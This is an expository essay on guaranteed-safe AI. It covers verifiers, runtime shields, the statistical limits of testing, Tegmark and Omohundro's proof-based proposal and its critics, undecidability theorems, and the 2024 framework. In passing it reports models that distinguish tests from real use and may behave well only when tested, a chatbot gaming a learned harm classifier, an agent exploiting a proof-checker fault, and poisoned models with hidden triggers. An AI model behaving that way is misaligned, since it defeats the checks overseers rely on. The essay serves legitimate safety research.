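# Guaranteed-safe AI: restricting learned systems to provably safe behaviour, and whether proof can justify trust

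## What it means to guarantee that a learned system is safe

Guaranteed-safe AI is the proposal to let an AI system act only in ways mathematically proved to be safe. The proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, including cases nobody has tried. People usually trust a dangerous machine because its makers know how it works. The makers of today's AI systems mostly do not know how their systems work, and the proposal is a response to that problem.

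Learned systems get their behaviour from training on data, and most of them are neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of additions, multiplications and simple switching steps, whose results depend on many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, a program runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the results are, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times. Engineers choose the operations, the examples and the measure of error, but not the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as specifying "how models learn, but not what they learn".

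### Why the parameters do not reveal the behaviour

A learned system is a black box when nobody can read its inner workings as rules, even if anyone with the file can print every weight. In an ordinary thermostat program, a reader can find the line that switches the heater off above a certain temperature. A trained network has no such line, because whatever rule it follows is spread over thousands or billions of numbers, none of which means much alone.

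Large language models, which are networks trained on text, have recently become good enough at mathematics to try reading a network's weights themselves. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of small networks that play simple video games. For three games that the researchers set up themselves and trained networks to play, Astra recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed the mechanics. In Whac-A-Mole, it mistook whacking a mole for an action that the player avoids. The group also trained small language models and poisoned some of them so that a keyword would make them produce gibberish. When the poisoning continued throughout training, Astra identified the poisoned model in all 10 runs, but it never found the keyword or described its effect. The group concluded that reading weights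 is "not yet a way to tell what a trained model will do".

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, got a similar result with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and image classifiers of about 125,000 weights, though mostly from single runs. Claude mistook one classifier, which sorted satellite pictures by type of land with 99.57% accuracy, for a classifier of animal photographs.

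Training causes this opacity, which is not inherent to neural networks. Goworek and colleagues also examined a network that Astra had written directly, weight by weight, to play the game Breakout. About 96% of its weights were zero, and two language models independently translated it back into a short program that chose the same move in all 49,189 game positions tested. Exact questions about a small network's weights can also be answered. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, gave Astra 1,461 problems on small networks and let it write its own analysis programs. It solved all 448 problems whose answer followed from the weights alone. Of its 243 failures, 228 concerned how trained networks would behave on real data that Astra had not seen, which is the kind of question that safety usually depends on.

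### A heater that must never exceed 60 degrees

A small example can introduce the parts of a guarantee. A learned controller runs an electric water heater. Once a minute, it reads the tank's temperature T, in degrees Celsius, and picks a power u between 0 (off) and 1 (full). The owner wants the water never to exceed 60 degrees.

The owner's wish becomes a safety specification when it is written as a formula, T ≤ 60 at every moment. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. Nobody can prove that this one holds from the controller alone, because the temperature also depends on the tank. The proof needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs change its surroundings. Here the model only needs to state that the temperature rises by at most 3u degrees in any minute, however much or little water the household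 draws.

These two statements imply that the controller may use power u only if T + 3u ≤ 60. The permitted set consists of the outputs that such a rule allows the learned system to produce in a given situation. At 54 degrees it contains every power, at 58.5 degrees every power up to one half, and at 60 degrees only "off". If the tank starts at or below 60 degrees, "off" is permitted, and any permitted power keeps the tank at or below 60 degrees for the next minute. The same argument applies to every later minute, so the controller always has a permitted output and the tank never exceeds 60 degrees.

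The owner now has a safety guarantee, which is a proof that the system will not violate the specification if the stated assumptions hold. Where chance plays a part, a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation also counts. A person can check an argument this short. For anything larger, engineers use a verifier, a procedure that establishes whether a system meets its specification, given the world model. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a system that violates the specification. Some verifiers also produce a proof certificate, a record of the proof that a small, simple program can check, so nobody has to trust its source. In 2024, a group of researchers defined guaranteed safe AI as the combination of a specification, a world model and a verifier.

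The rule is conservative, meaning it rules out some safe behaviour to rule out all unsafe behaviour. If the real tank gains only 2 degrees a minute at full power, full power at 58 degrees would do no harm. The rule allows only two thirds of full power at that temperature, so the household waits a little longer for hot water.

Suppose, more realistically, that the heating element stays hot after the power goes off and can add another 2 degrees. Water at 59 degrees with a hot element still meets the specification, but it could reach 61 even if the power is cut immediately. The safe set excludes this state because it contains only states from which some choice of actions can keep the system safe indefinitely, whatever the modelled surroundings do. To keep the tank inside the safe set, the rule must cut the power earlier.

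The proof depends on conditions that it does not establish. The thermometer must read correctly, the switch must cut the power, and the figure of 3 degrees a minute must be true of this tank. These conditions belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. If the thermometer sticks at 50, the water may boil even though the proof is valid. The owner may also have asked for the wrong thing. A heater that never switches on meets the specification, and water at 60 degrees can still scald a hand. The specification gap is the difference between what someone formally specified and what people meant or needed.

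### Three routes to a guarantee

One way to use these parts is to prove a property of the trained system itself. The heater's network is a fixed function from temperature to power, so a verifier can try to show that T + 3u ≤ 60 holds for every temperature from 0 to 60. It might split that range into small intervals and work through the network step by step to find the range of powers each interval can produce. The verifier needs access to the weights, but nobody has to read them as rules. A retrained network needs a new proof. The proof also requires a formal description of the inputs, which is easy to give for a temperature but hard for a photograph. The benchmark by Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani included problems of this type, such as deciding whether two networks agree on every input within a given range and supplying a certificate or a counterexample. Astra passed all 15 verification problems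 that could be settled from the weights alone, but only 32 of the 57 that depended on unseen real data.

Another way is to restrict the system's outputs while it runs. A small program between the controller and the heating element passes on any permitted power and replaces any other with the highest permitted one. The proof in the previous section covers this arrangement and doesn't depend on how the controller works. It would still hold if the owner replaced the network with a program that chose powers at random, or with one written to boil the tank. So restriction can give a guarantee without any understanding of the learned system.

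In *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) surveyed methods of this kind, including shields, which are components that block or replace any action outside the permitted set. They point out that nobody can verify a system in advance while it is still learning, even if it happens to be safe, because nobody knows how it will behave. A shield needs a specification and a model of the parts of the environment that matter for safety, and its guarantee lasts only as long as it stays in place. It must also respond immediately, because the environment keeps changing, and detect danger early enough to prevent it.

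Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, favour this approach for similar reasons. They argue that simple guards around an AI component can give strong assurance for the whole system on weak assumptions about the component, though they describe proposals for the wider "Guaranteed Safe AI" programme as speculative. They also identify the main weakness of guards, which is that a guard may need a learned system to supply its inputs, and this puts a black box back in the trusted base. The heater's guard needs only one thermometer reading, but a self-driving car's guard needs the positions of other vehicles, which usually have to come from another learned system.

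The remaining way is to have the learned system produce an artefact, such as a program or a design, that somebody proves safe before anyone uses it. For example, a system asked for a thermostat writes an ordinary control program and a proof certificate, and a checker accepts or rejects the pair. The learned system itself can be opaque, because only an accepted program controls the heater. This approach suits tasks that a fixed artefact can do, and is much less suited to holding a conversation or driving through town. The certificate also does not show that the proof's assumptions are true. Bloomfield and Rushby observe of automated reasoning in general that certificates can establish that a conclusion follows from its premises, but its truth still depends on the choice of premises.

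### What testing can establish

Engineers more often justify trust by testing, which works well when safety requirements are modest. A short calculation shows its limits. Suppose that each trial fails independently with the same unknown probability p. The chance that n trials all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three and, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had.

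The trouble begins when failures must be extremely rare. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this requirement is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it still has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a rough scale of assurance from weak to exceptional, with the exceptional level meant for risks to human existence. Applying the rule of three to their levels gives the following test times.

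| Level of assurance | Failures per hour, at most | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 in a thousand | 3 thousand | 4 months | 3 hours |
| Modest | 1 in a million | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| Strong | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |
| Exceptional | 1 in a trillion | 3 trillion | 342 million years | 342,000 years |

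Two papers of 1993 established this point for software, long before the current kind of AI existed. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no prior knowledge of a program should expect after watching it run for a time t₀ without failure. The probability that it survives a further time t comes out as t₀/(t + t₀). For t = t₀ this is one half, so 1,000 clean hours give only even odds of another 1,000. Even odds of surviving a billion hours would take a billion clean hours first, or about 115,000 years. (The rule of three gives three times as much because it asks for 95% confidence in a rate.)

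In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester would have to wait, on average, to see one failure. For a system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission, the wait would be more than 1.1 million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Budgets for such expensive systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

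They also examined two apparent shortcuts. The first is to remove faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. For six experimental programs, finding the last fault that mattered would alone have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The second is to have several teams write separate versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

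Airliners still meet their targets, and Bloomfield and Rushby explain how. Engineers study the design until they have good reason to believe that it contains no faults, and only then test it. If they start out 95% confident of this, n hours of testing without failure justify expecting about 10n more. Few aircraft fly in the first year of service, so that year might require confidence over only 100,000 hours, for which 10,000 hours of failure-free testing are enough. Experience in service then supports confidence in the following years. This method requires a close understanding of the design. Engineers lack that understanding of a learned system, so proofs or guards have to fill a gap of several orders of magnitude between what testing can show and what the target requires.

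Even the impractical test times in the table rest on the assumption that the system will keep meeting the same mix of conditions as in the tests, and will keep failing at the same rate. If a heater runs without fault all summer, that is little evidence that it will work in January. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody knew how to use a figure from one environment to work out the figure for another. Software updates, attackers and errors that build up slowly can all break the assumption. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, it has also become more common for language models to distinguish tests from real use, and a system that can do so may behave well only during tests.

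A proof also depends on an assumption about the future. The future must stay within the world model, but it need not resemble the past. For the heater, this assumption rests on a few facts that an engineer can measure. For larger systems it can be the weakest point because, as Littlewood and Strigini put it, a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, not to the product in the real world. They thought proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no problem that qualified.

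## Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that only proof can make powerful AI safe

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, claim that only mathematical proof can guarantee human control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at any intellectual task. Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro works at Beneficial AI Research in California. They want safeguards that would hold against an adversary, which might be an AI system cleverer than its guards or a malicious person using one. Careful laboratories cannot remove this danger, they argue, because anyone can alter and run a model whose weights are public. Their argument runs as follows:

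1. No system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.
2. Anyone can check a proof cheaply, without trusting or understanding whoever produced it.
3. Tests can reveal flaws but cannot show that there are none, and a cleverer adversary will look for the flaws that the testers missed.
4. If no proof of a system's safety exists, there is some way to violate its safety, and a powerful enough adversary may find it.
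5. Therefore powerful AI should act on the world only through systems that provably comply with rules set by people.

A proof shows that something is impossible within a mathematical description, but an adversary can attack whatever the description leaves out. Critics have concentrated on this gap.

The premise that checking a proof is easier than finding one is well supported. Finding a proof means searching among candidates whose number grows exponentially with the proof's length, whereas checking one means going through it line by line. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. The checker is about 300 lines of code and can check proofs from all of standard mathematics. People would need to understand this checker and the specification, but not the proof or the system that found it.

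Trust in a proof still depends on the checker being correct. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) reports that the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed four faults in 2026 that could have let it accept an invalid proof. AI systems had helped find the faults, and an OpenAI agent used one of them to "prove" a falsehood in two ways. Keeping the checker small and running a second, independent one both reduce this risk.

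A good test record is also weaker evidence of safety when a system faces an adversary. The rule of three applies when the inputs in use resemble the inputs in testing. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, so a flaw that only one input in a trillion triggers can cause a failure every time once the attacker knows that input.

Tegmark and Omohundro claim that a system that cannot be proved safe must have a flaw. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, according to which any statement that holds in every situation satisfying a set of axioms has a finite proof from those axioms. They add that a computer has only finitely many states. For an exactly described finite machine, the claim is correct even without Gödel's theorem, because a complete list of the states it can reach either includes a violation or proves that the machine is safe. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory has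 more possible states than the observable universe has atoms, so this proof may be far too long to write down. In practice, people face systems for which nobody has found a proof, and such a system may have no flaw.

Their case for explicit proofs therefore depends more on a claim about trust, that a clever adversary can manufacture evidence and manipulate beliefs but cannot get an invalid proof past a sound checker. They consider this protection worth "a fair amount of inconvenience" and possibly a very large expense.

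### Programs that carry proofs and hardware that checks them

The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in a 1998 thesis. A program arrives with a proof certificate, which the receiving computer checks before running the program. Necula's early applications covered modest properties, such as type safety (a program never treats one kind of data as another). Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the method to any rule that people can specify formally.

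Tegmark and Omohundro would enforce the rules with provably compliant hardware, devices that physically cannot act until a secure chip has checked that the action complies. They call the rules for a device a provable contract. For example, an AI system that writes a program to control a drone would send the program and its certificate to the drone. The drone's chip would check them against the contract and start the motors only if the check succeeded. If sensors detected that someone had opened the casing, the chip would erase the cryptographic keys it needs to work. Further rules would govern how the contract can be changed, for example by requiring a vote.

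Several of their suggested contracts need no theory of what is harmful. An AI program could have an expiry date, after which no compliant chip would run it. A chip with a location sensor could work only within a permitted area. Chips could also require a steady supply of digital tokens from a regulator, who could shut down every AI system that depended on those chips by stopping the supply. All of these contracts would work even if the AI system were a black box, because they restrict the hardware it runs on.

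For the most powerful AI, Tegmark and Omohundro go further and expect the deployed system generally not to be a neural network. They argue that neural networks are good at learning because a training program can improve their weights in small steps, and that this advantage ends when training does. People could then replace the network with ordinary code that does the same job and comes with a proof. Either a language model would write this code directly, or another AI system would extract it from the trained network.

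The evidence for extraction is slight. Tegmark's example in his talk *Provably Safe AI* is a small network that learned to add binary numbers. An automatic tool turned it into a short program, and the researchers then proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Addition is much simpler than conversation or scientific research, and GPT-6 Astra, reading the weights of networks trained on simple video games, mostly missed the games' mechanics. Having a model write out its own knowledge as code may require a system that is already an AGI, as Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge, and some researchers think that this would be too late.

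### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In the best-known criticism of the proposal, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs will not give strong guarantees against the major AI threats in the near term. Omohundro replied at length in the comments on the post, where other readers added examples.

Dickson's most general point is that people can prove things about symbols but not about physical objects. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification guaranteed against failures caused by software bugs, but not against a defective transistor or a bad landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for only about 20% of the risk. He argues that no engineered system comes with the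 kind of proof about its physical behaviour that Tegmark and Omohundro want.

Omohundro replied with the example of bridges. Engineers have precise rules for designing them and know where those rules apply, and bridges rarely fall. A proof checker could certify that a design follows the rules, so nobody would have to trust the designer. Another reader objected that the rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand. Someone who wanted a collapse could search for a design that obeys every rule and falls anyway. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary, and said that designers would have to consider every action available to a specified class of adversaries.

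His reply shows that proof can make ordinary engineering more trustworthy, but it does not answer Dickson's objection when there is an adversary, because the guarantee would then depend on a complete list of what the adversary can do. Omohundro himself described Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips that illustrates the difficulty. In the usual digital model of a chip, reading one memory cell leaves the others unchanged. In a real chip, reading the same cells repeatedly can flip nearby bits, and attackers can use this to extract cryptographic keys. Omohundro proposes to model the chip's electrical behaviour as well and to rewrite programs so that they avoid the dangerous access patterns, but nobody knew the model needed this addition until someone discovered the attack.

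Living things are much harder to model than chips. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI systems for biochemical design would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans". Dickson replies that predicting a new virus's effects exactly would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likens the demand to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". A reader of Dickson's post added that a harmless-looking piece of DNA might do damage by some indirect route. A proof would have to rule out every such route, including those biologists have not yet discovered.

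Omohundro pointed out that proofs do not always need simulations. Conservation of energy, for example, limits how far a weight on a spring can swing, without anyone calculating its path. Nobody knows a comparable law that separates harmful DNA from harmless DNA. His main reply was that he had a simpler scheme in mind, in which a synthesis machine would make only sequences digitally signed by a body that had judged them safe. The proof would cover the signature check and the machine's resistance to tampering. Another comment on the post made a similar complaint, that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than the actual proposal, which included machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

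This answers Dickson's objection by giving up the original promise. People would still have to judge which sequences are safe. If they signed a dangerous one, the machine would make it without breaking its guarantee.

Dickson's example about human minds is a chatbot that must not produce misinformation. Its makers cannot know who will read or repost an answer, so they do not know whose mind to model. They would also struggle to write the specification, because a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context. Tegmark and Omohundro propose to require proof that a human being is behind media content. That might stop armies of automated accounts, but it would not establish whether a message is misleading. They respond to the worry that nobody can yet specify "Don't harm humans" by saying that researchers can start with easier properties such as computer security. This is a sensible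 place to start, but it does not answer the objection.

Computer security is well suited to proofs because a program is a formal object, but one reader found a difficulty even there. An AI system's program might exchange ordinary messages with an internet database server that has an unknown flaw, and a particular series of innocent-looking messages would trigger the flaw. Proving the program harmless would require a full description of every system it might affect.

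Under Omohundro's approach, the owners of each server would prove that it withstands any message, so the sender would not have to prove anything about other people's machines. The same reader had already granted that such proofs should not be especially difficult. This answers the objection in principle, but it requires rebuilding much of the world's infrastructure, since every unproved server remains a target. Omohundro accepted that the changeover might bring "great hardship and loss of life", and that a hostile AI system might hide and run on machines outside the scheme. For the long term, he favours designs that would require all AI systems to operate under a single proven infrastructure.

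Dickson also argued that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a machine matches the design in the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro had already described an attack that exploits this, in which a tiny capacitor hidden on a chip charges whenever a rare instruction runs and eventually opens a back door. Their remedies include protected manufacturing, tamper sensors and hardware that is easy to inspect. They list most of these as research problems for others to solve, so this objection also remains open.

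Omohundro's optimism has held up best on the difficulty of writing proofs. In 2024 he reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. According to Kang and Kim, OpenAI released more than 700 AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, many with versions that Lean can check. AI has also made proofs about ordinary software much easier to produce. But Dickson had expected AI to help with proving. His doubts were about modelling the world, measuring its initial state and specifying harm, and a better theorem prover does none of these.

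### Why no verifier can accept every safe program

A different objection comes from the theory of computation and would apply even if everyone had perfect models. It starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved, in a slightly different form, that no program can answer this question correctly for all programs. Suppose a program D could. Then a programmer could write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses D to predict whether that program halts when given its own text as input. G runs for ever if D predicts that the program will halt, and halts if D predicts that it won't. When G is given its own text, D's prediction is wrong either way, so D cannot exist.

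A short argument carries this result over to safety. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, presents it with programs that must never open a safe, following an earlier construction by Alfonseca and colleagues. Take any program M and build a new program P that works in two steps:

1. Simulate M internally, without any outside effect.
2. If the simulation halts, open the safe.

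P opens the safe if and only if M halts, so P complies with the rule if and only if M runs for ever. Suppose a sound verifier V eventually accepts every safe program. We could then find out whether M halts by running M and, at the same time, running V on P. If M halts, P is unsafe, and V will never accept it because V is sound. If M runs for ever, P is safe, and V will eventually accept it. So either M will halt or V will accept P, and we learn the answer from whichever happens. This procedure would solve the halting problem for every M, which Turing showed to be impossible, so V cannot exist.

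The limit is one-sided because anyone can confirm that a program is unsafe by running it until it opens the safe, but no amount of running it can confirm that it never will. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so only a proof of the conjecture would show that it is safe. The conjecture was still open in November 2026. In a trial, the program examined every even number up to 2,000,004 without opening the safe.

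### What the theorems of 2026 add

Kang and Kim ask whether a sufficiently capable AI system could overcome this limit. They consider any arrangement in which a learned system suggests proofs and an exact checker tests them, with a computable rule for when to give up. They prove that every such arrangement gives up on infinitely many statements that have proofs. A better system finds more proofs in the same time, but its failure to find one never shows that none exists.

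Pérez-Acle shows that for any sound verifier, a programmer can write a safe program that the verifier cannot accept, using a copy of the verifier and a roughly fixed amount of extra code. The program searches for a certificate that the verifier would accept for this very program, and opens the safe if it finds one. Accepting the program would therefore make it unsafe, so a sound verifier cannot accept it. The search never succeeds and the program never acts, so it is safe. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple verifiers of 64 to 409 characters, and the extra code took up between 938 and 949 characters each time.

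A time limit on programs makes verification possible, but not necessarily fast. If a program may run for at most T steps, a verifier can run it for T steps and observe what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no verifier that is always right can do much better in the worst case, because a program can run the verifier on its own code and then do the opposite of what the verdict implies. He tested eight verifiers against programs of this kind, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, and only the one that used the full time was always right. This bears on Tegmark and Omohundro's remark that real computers are finite. Finiteness guarantees that an answer exists, but finding it may take a number of steps that doubles with each extra bit of memory.

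These are worst cases, and Pérez-Acle also measured how often the difficulty arises by chance. He generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the programs whose status he could establish, a 128-step test missed no unsafe ones. In a separate set of 483,641 very short programs, sound methods reached a verdict on safety for 98.2% and were never wrong. Random programs of at most 24 instructions are weak evidence about the software an AI system would write, and an adversary would not choose programs at random. Still, the results suggest that the limit matters mainly when someone writes a program to defeat the verifier.

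In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) proves a further theorem but concludes more from it than it supports. Hasan measures the complexity of a case by the length of the shortest program that can print it. The theorem states that for any sound formal system, there is a complexity threshold such that the system cannot prove that a case both complies with a policy and exceeds the threshold. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs, find the first one of this kind and print the case, so the case would not be complex.

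Hasan's argument only rules out proofs about complexity. It does not show that no verifier can certify every compliant case above the threshold, as Hasan concludes, because a verifier can certify a case without proving how complex it is. Suppose a rule requires every reading in a temperature log to be at most 60 degrees. A long log of irregular readings can be arbitrarily complex, but a simple program can still establish that it complies by checking each reading once.

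### Designing systems so that a proof exists

Omohundro responds to the halting problem by arguing that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design their systems for verification from the start. Kang and Kim agree that undecidability does not prevent this. Turing's theorem rules out a single procedure that correctly sorts all programs, but not a proof that a particular program is safe.

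The usual method is to find an invariant, which is a property that holds at the start, stays true after every step of the program and rules out a violation. For the water heater, the invariant is that the temperature is at or below 60 degrees. Designers can also limit a part whose behaviour they cannot predict. Omohundro gives the example of a search that might never finish. A timer can stop the search and switch to a safe alternative, so the proof only has to cover the timer and the alternative.

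With proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program must also supply the proof. The program that simulates M and then opens the safe would come without a proof, so compliant hardware would not run it and could reject it without having to determine whether M halts.

This reply refutes the claim that undecidability makes proved safety impossible. Every sound verifier still refuses some safe programs, and some safe programs have no proof in a given formal theory. For idealised programs with unlimited memory, the existence of safe programs without proofs contradicts the premise that a system without a proof must have a flaw. Refusing some safe programs does little harm if the verifier accepts everything that people need. The Linux operating system, for example, has a verifier for small programs that extend its core. It admits only those it can prove safe, so programmers have to write extensions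 that it can verify.

The theorems do not show how much capability AI would lose through such refusals. That depends on whether code with a proof can do what trained networks do, and the binary adder is weak evidence that it can. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to write verified software but thinks such software would be uncompetitive as a substitute for generally capable AI. Tegmark and Omohundro would address competition with a worldwide legal standard binding the makers of powerful hardware. In his talk, Tegmark also called for a ban on AGI without quantitative safety bounds and compared the ban to the rules for selling medicines. Such bounds can be limits on the probability of harm, a weaker requirement than proving harm impossible. In 2024, Tegmark and Omohundro joined other researchers in proposing a framework that accepts probabilistic guarantees and several levels of rigour.

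## The Guaranteed Safe AI framework of 2024

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 co-authors, including Tegmark and Omohundro, published the framework in the 2024 position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They define guaranteed safe AI as AI systems with high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees, such as limits on the probability of harm. A world model, a safety specification and a verifier together produce the guarantee.

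The ambition comes from older branches of engineering. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a podcast interview with two of the co-authors, Nora Ammann said that about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Engineers can now put the chance of collapse below one in a million for a particular bridge and load. Ben Goldhaber hoped for similar statements about AI, such as that a system planning for a power network has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving its specified tolerances.

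The world model is separate from the AI system. A language model may represent the world in its weights, but the guarantee does not depend on that representation. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme set out to build an arrangement in which a powerful system proposes outputs, which take effect only if the verifier accepts them.

The paper grades world models from 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10. Zero means the component is missing or gives no guarantee. Higher levels would give more safety but are usually harder to achieve.

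| Component | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | A trained network that predicts the temperature but that nobody can read | Equations for the tank, perhaps drafted with machine learning, that experts have checked in full | Equations with a proof that they safely approximate the laws of physics |
| Specification (0–7) | People's verdicts on some test runs | A readable rule in which a trained network defines some terms, such as "scalding" | A formula for everything people could want, in every situation |
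| Verifier (0–10) | A few trial runs | A systematic search for inputs that cause a failure | A formal proof that the limit holds, or holds with a stated probability |

The components all have to be good together. A flawless proof about a simulator that nobody can interpret establishes only what the simulator will predict. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" does not require the top level on every scale, and where a direct proof is out of reach, it also accepts a proof that the system will approach safety as data or computing power grows. Such a proof is much weaker than it sounds, because it may not establish anything about how safe the system is today.

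### Turning "never give harmful advice" into a formula

Mistakes in a specification are harder to find than mistakes in a world model. Engineers can compare a world model with measurements and correct it, but they can compare a specification only with people's judgement of what they meant.

Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot that never gives harmful advice. Any harm happens after someone reads the answer, and it depends on who that person is. Recommending aspirin is reasonable for most adults with a headache but may endanger someone who takes blood thinners. A rule about the chatbot's words alone cannot distinguish these cases. The framework includes a world model so that specifications can refer to outcomes. For this chatbot, the world model would have to describe the readers.

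The clinic could start with hand-written rules. "Never recommend more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day" is precise enough for a doctor to read and a program to check. But a list of such rules covers only the harms its writers thought of. A dose limit would not catch an answer telling a patient that chest pain will pass by itself. A broader rule, such as "never discourage anyone from seeking care they need", would cover this answer, but someone would have to define "need".

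Even a precise definition may be impossible to enforce exactly, because undecidability limits guards on language models as well as program verifiers. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves this for models that can produce any finite text. If no algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permissible ones.

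The clinic could train a network to recognise harms instead of listing them. Doctors label thousands of answers as harmful or harmless, the network learns to predict the labels, and the specification requires every answer to get a low harm score. This can catch harms that nobody listed. However, any proof is now about the score, and the trusted base includes the network that computes it, which is a black box.

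Such a stand-in measure also becomes less reliable when a system optimises against it. Suppose the network wrongly passes one harmful answer in 1,000, and its errors are independent. A single harmful answer that the chatbot produces by accident has a 0.1% chance of passing. If the chatbot instead tries 1,000 different harmful answers, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 10,000 attempts, it is almost certain that at least one will pass.

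This can happen even if the chatbot does not aim at harm. If patients like to be reassured and training rewards answers they like, it will favour reassuring answers, including harmful ones that the network fails to recognise. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The clinic can add each failure it finds to the training data, but it has no proof that it has found them all.

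A conservative stand-in avoids this problem. It is a property that is easier to define than safety and that guarantees safety. If it really does imply safety, no amount of searching can find something unsafe that has the property. Ammann gives a biological example in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds and others. Dickson had argued that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann answers that a proof of harmlessness needs much less. A modeller could check whether any pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus into a cell. If none could, the virus cannot infect anyone. The rule would also forbid some helpful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts as a consequence of being conservative.

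The example replaces an impossible calculation with a very hard one, but its soundness depends on biology. HIV, for instance, normally enters a cell by attaching to two different human proteins in turn, so a model that checked only for a single pair sufficient for entry could miss it. Part of Dickson's objection therefore remains, since someone would have to show that the check covers every route of infection.

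For the clinic, a conservative stand-in might let the chatbot send only leaflets that doctors have approved. This still fails if the chatbot sends the heartburn leaflet to someone having a heart attack, because the choice of leaflet is harmful even though every sentence in it is true and approved. A rule about which leaflet suits which patient would bring back the original problem. The clinic could have the chatbot answer every question with "see a doctor", but that would make the chatbot useless. Refusing to answer can also be dangerous, for example when a patient describes an overdose. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* makes this point about guards in general.

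A verifier can also check for recoverability instead of safety. Ammann describes a setup in which an advanced controller runs a machine while a simpler, more cautious one stands by. The verifier only has to show that the simpler controller could still bring the machine back to safety after the next step or two. This suits heaters and aircraft but not medical advice, because a backup can't undo advice that a patient has already followed.

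The remaining option is to write rules about the AI system itself. For example, Skalse suggests forbidding it to communicate outside certain channels, copy itself to other computers, change its own code or obtain certain kinds of information. These properties concern computers, so engineers can define them precisely. In the clinic, such rules could ensure that the chatbot's answers appear only on a doctor's screen. The doctor might then catch bad advice, but the rules would not improve the advice.

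Ammann describes a stricter rule of this kind, intended to stop an AI system from hiding messages in its answers. The system must prove that its answer is the only correct one. It can then only give that answer or decline, so it can choose at most one bit of the information it conveys. This could work for a mathematical problem with a single solution, but not for medical advice, which has countless acceptable wordings.

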